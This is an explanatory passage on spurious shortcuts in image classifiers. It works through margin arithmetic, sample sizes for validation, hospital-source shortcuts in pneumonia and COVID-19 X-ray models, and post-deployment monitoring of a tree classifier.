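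Li and colleagues' own solution, the Last Layer Ensemble, trains one final layer on ordinary pictures, another on pictures with swapped backgrounds and a third on pictures with swapped objects. A further layer estimates which of these kinds a new picture resembles and weights the three layers' predictions accordingly. Developers have to know the kinds of shortcut in advance but don't need to label them in each picture.

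### Why fixing one shortcut can expose another

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains the effect with a simple linear model. Each feature has a strength, the natural logarithm of its matched share divided by its mismatched share. If the core feature points to the right answer, the classifier is correct whenever this margin is positive:

margin = core strength + strengths of uncorrected features that match the label − strengths of those that don't

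In the training city, cars match the label on 90% of streets, so their strength is ln(90/10) = 2.2. Suppose that the visible tree signal is right 88% of the time, for a strength of 2.0, and that a watermark matches the label 80% of the time, for a strength of 1.4. If the three are otherwise independent, the margins are:

| Street | No correction | Watermark corrected | Cars corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
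| Both features match | 5.6 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Only cars mismatched | 1.2 | −0.2 | 3.4 |
| Only watermark mismatched | 2.8 | 4.2 | 0.6 |
| Both mismatched | −1.6 | −0.2 | 0.6 |

Before the correction, the watermark and the trees together outweighed the cars on streets where only the cars mismatched. The correction removes the watermark's contribution, so the classifier gets those streets wrong even though its weight on cars has not increased. A wider accuracy gap therefore does not by itself show that the classifier relies more on the other shortcut.

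The order of corrections also matters in this example. Correcting only the cars makes every margin positive, because the trees are stronger than the one remaining spurious feature. In this model, correcting more features never reduces the lowest margin, though it can reduce the margins of other groups.

Alavi tested these predictions on a version of Waterbirds with a watermark as a second spurious feature. Correcting for the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was mismatched. Correcting for the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on pictures where only the background was mismatched. Worst-group accuracy still rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background correction, 85.8% with the watermark correction, and 98.2% with both.

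On UrbanCars, Alavi raised worst-group accuracy from 20.0% to 94.1% by training on pictures with exactly swapped backgrounds and objects. Group DRO reached 80.5% and DFR 86.9%, both with group labels. But exact swaps are possible only because UrbanCars images are assembled from separate cut-outs. When software generated the edits instead, worst-group accuracy was 72.0%, partly because many edits failed to change the background. *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (2024) reports a similar 71.6% from a method that does not use group labels.

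Some correction methods have the same problem. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025), which presents an attribution-penalty method, acknowledges it as a key limitation and argues that it arises mainly when developers identify the shortcuts. The list of suspect features is therefore as important as the penalty.

An editing test that counts only changed answers can miss items for that list. Alavi gave a network eight shortcuts, so changing any one of them rarely changed the answer. A test based on changed answers found none of the shortcuts in three of five training runs, while a test based on score changes found all eight. This is another reason for the city to record score changes.

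### How many photographs a check needs

With two photographs in a group, as in Delzer and Bender's validation sets, a classifier that is right half the time will score 100% in one test out of four. The standard error shows how much a measured accuracy typically varies by chance:

standard error = √[accuracy × (1 − accuracy) ÷ number of photographs]

For a true accuracy of 80% and 100 photographs, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. About 95% of such tests would give a result between 72% and 88%.

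Detecting an improvement takes more photographs, because both measurements vary. With the usual conventions (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real gain), the number for each test is about

7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the accuracies before and after the correction. Testing both versions on the same photographs is more efficient, because only the answers that change matter. If the correction fixes a share *f* of the answers and spoils a share *s*, the city needs about

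7.85 × (*f* + *s*) ÷ (*f* − *s*)²

The table gives rounded numbers for one group, assuming that the correction spoils 2% of the answers:

| True accuracy before and after | Different photographs, per test | Same photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 80% | 80 | 50 |
| 70% and 80% | 290 | 110 |
| 75% and 80% | 1,090 | 280 |
| 78% and 80% | 6,500 | 1,180 |

In the training city, each mismatched group makes up 5% of the photographs, so the city would have to label about 2,200 random photographs to get 110 from each. It could save work by first sorting the photographs with a car detector, then looking for streets with trees only in photographs without cars and for treeless streets only in photographs with cars.

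The lowest measured accuracy among many groups also tends to be lower than that group's true accuracy. If all eight groups have a true accuracy of 80% and the city tests 100 photographs from each, the lowest measured accuracy will average about 74%. Measuring that group again on new photographs would remove this bias.

The same arithmetic separates the strong results in the Whac-A-Mole study from the weak ones. The study's supplement, *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023), gives 500 test pictures in total, while *GRIT* (2025) gives 1,000, so each single mismatch covers 125 or 250 pictures. The increase from 11.2 to 26.9 points is much too large to be chance. But Li and colleagues also mark a method as amplifying the background shortcut when the loss grew from 15.3 to 15.8 points, a difference of about one picture.

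Many of ImageNet's training pictures of cartons carry a watermark, which classifiers can use as a shortcut. Adding a watermark to every test picture lowered a standard network's overall accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4% but raised its accuracy on cartons by 40 points. Training on pictures with altered textures seemed to increase reliance on the watermark. In a related experiment, it raised the gain on cartons from 30 to 36 points, but that difference is only three pictures because the test set has 50 cartons.

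Sample size also matters when people inspect edited training photographs. If 50 inspected edits contain no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as 5.8% (the 95% upper limit). In Alavi's bird experiment, with only the background corrected, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4% when 5% of the edits had swapped in the wrong kind of bird. Alavi calculates that the training could tolerate an error rate of about 3%. Confirming a rate that low would take roughly 100 inspected edits without a mistake.

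### Pneumonia detection in new hospitals

A test on photographs from the same sources can look excellent even when it includes thousands of them. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, or both. They then tested the networks on new patients from the same source and on patients from elsewhere, including a network of hospitals in Indiana. The table gives the AUC:

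| Training source | Same source | Other training hospital | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

The network trained on both sources scored much better than the others on the two hospitals' combined images, but most of its advantage came from telling the hospitals apart. Its AUC was 0.733 within the NIH images and 0.805 within the Mount Sinai images, about the same as the networks trained on one source. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images, so ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A separate network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of images from these two sources.

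To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. When the pneumonia rate was 5% at each hospital, the AUC was 0.739 on new patients from the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. Strengthening the shortcut, by setting the rates to 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, raised the AUC to 0.899 on new patients from the training hospitals but lowered it to 0.641 in Indiana.

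The Indiana set had 3,807 images but only 39 cases of pneumonia. For the network trained on both sources, the 95% interval in Indiana ran from 0.745 to 0.885. The two smaller drops in Indiana, for the networks each trained on one source, could therefore be due to chance.

### COVID-19 detection

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined an even stronger link between source and disease. As was common early in the pandemic, they took X-rays of patients with COVID-19 from scientific publications and websites, and X-rays of patients without it from one American hospital. Any difference between the sources therefore predicted the label perfectly. Networks trained on this data did well on held-back images, but lost half their predictive performance on images from hospitals in Spain.

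Swapping the markers that show the left or right side of the body changed the networks' scores more than swapping random patches of the same size. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did poorly on the other collection, even though the positive and negative cases they were trained on came from the same region.

DeGrave and colleagues warn that a test at another hospital can still miss a shortcut. The patient's position differed between positive and negative cases in both collections, so a network could rely on it in either one. Similarly, a tree classifier might do well in a new city only because cars and trees appear together there too. The city should measure accuracy by group and repeat the editing tests in each new place.

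Later COVID-19 detectors still lost accuracy on outside data, though many remained useful. *An automated COVID-19 triage pipeline using artificial intelligence based on chest radiographs* (2022) reports an AUC of 0.925 on data from its own source and 0.839 and 0.798 on data from two others. In *Deep Neural Network Augments Performance of Junior Residents in Diagnosing COVID-19 Pneumonia* (2023), the AUC fell from 0.952 to 0.859. Shortcuts are only one possible cause of these drops, since patients and labels also differ between hospitals.

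*COVID-19 Pneumonia Diagnosis Using Medical Images* (2025) reports that a network detected more than 98% of cases in images from 19 countries. The figure comes from cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the data for testing. Unless each test part comes from hospitals absent from training, the result has the same weakness as the pooled pneumonia test.

Performance can also change within one hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 network on two sets of patients from one institution. The AUC was 0.76 on the set ending in February 2021 and 0.67 on the set ending in January 2022.

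### Monitoring the classifier in use

After release, the city can run a car detector alongside the tree classifier and track how often cars and the answer "trees" occur together. One simple measure is the share of "trees" answers on streets with cars minus the share on streets without them. It needs no new labels. For the two classifiers from the earlier example, one using both trees and cars and the other using trees alone, the differences in percentage points would be:

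| | Training city | Balanced city |
|---|---|---|
| True difference in tree cover | 80 | 0 |
| Answers of the classifier that uses cars | 79 | 26 |
| Answers of the tree-only classifier | 61 | 0 |

In the training city, the classifier that uses cars comes closer to the true association between cars and trees, because the tree-only classifier's mistakes dilute it. The measure reveals the shortcut only in the balanced city, and only if someone knows that cars and trees are unrelated there. A change in the measure is therefore a reason to label some photographs. With 500 streets with cars and 500 without, the standard error is about 3 points, so a change of a few points may be due to chance.

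The city also has to choose carefully which photographs to label. As with referring photographs to a person, the mistakes that cars cause are among the streets where the classifier gives the answer that the presence or absence of cars suggests. Of the streets with cars and the answer "trees", about 3 in 100 would have no trees in the training city, compared with 24 in 100 in the balanced city. Labeling a regular sample from all four combinations of cars and answers would show this change and also catch other kinds of mistake.

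The mismatched photographs can then help repair the classifier. In *Stable but Wrong* (2026), adding a small marker changed 33.5% of a network's answers on 9,000 test images. Correcting the network with 50 relevant counterexamples reduced this to about 10% and raised accuracy on automobiles, the affected class, from 48.3% to 80.5%. Correcting it with 50 comparable images without the marker reduced its sensitivity to the marker by 14.6 points less than the counterexamples did.

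Some changes call for a full review, even if the monitoring figures look normal:

- **A new class.** Adding "car park" to the possible answers could cause the spurious feature collision described earlier.
- **A new target.** The city has to decide again which content counts as evidence, and check that earlier corrections have not removed what the new target needs.
- **A new camera.** At Mount Sinai, the wards and the emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers. A network could tell their images apart perfectly, and pneumonia rates differed between them (41.1% and 32.8%).
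- **A new site.** The city needs labelled photographs from every group there, since both the link between cars and trees and the appearance of the trees may differ.
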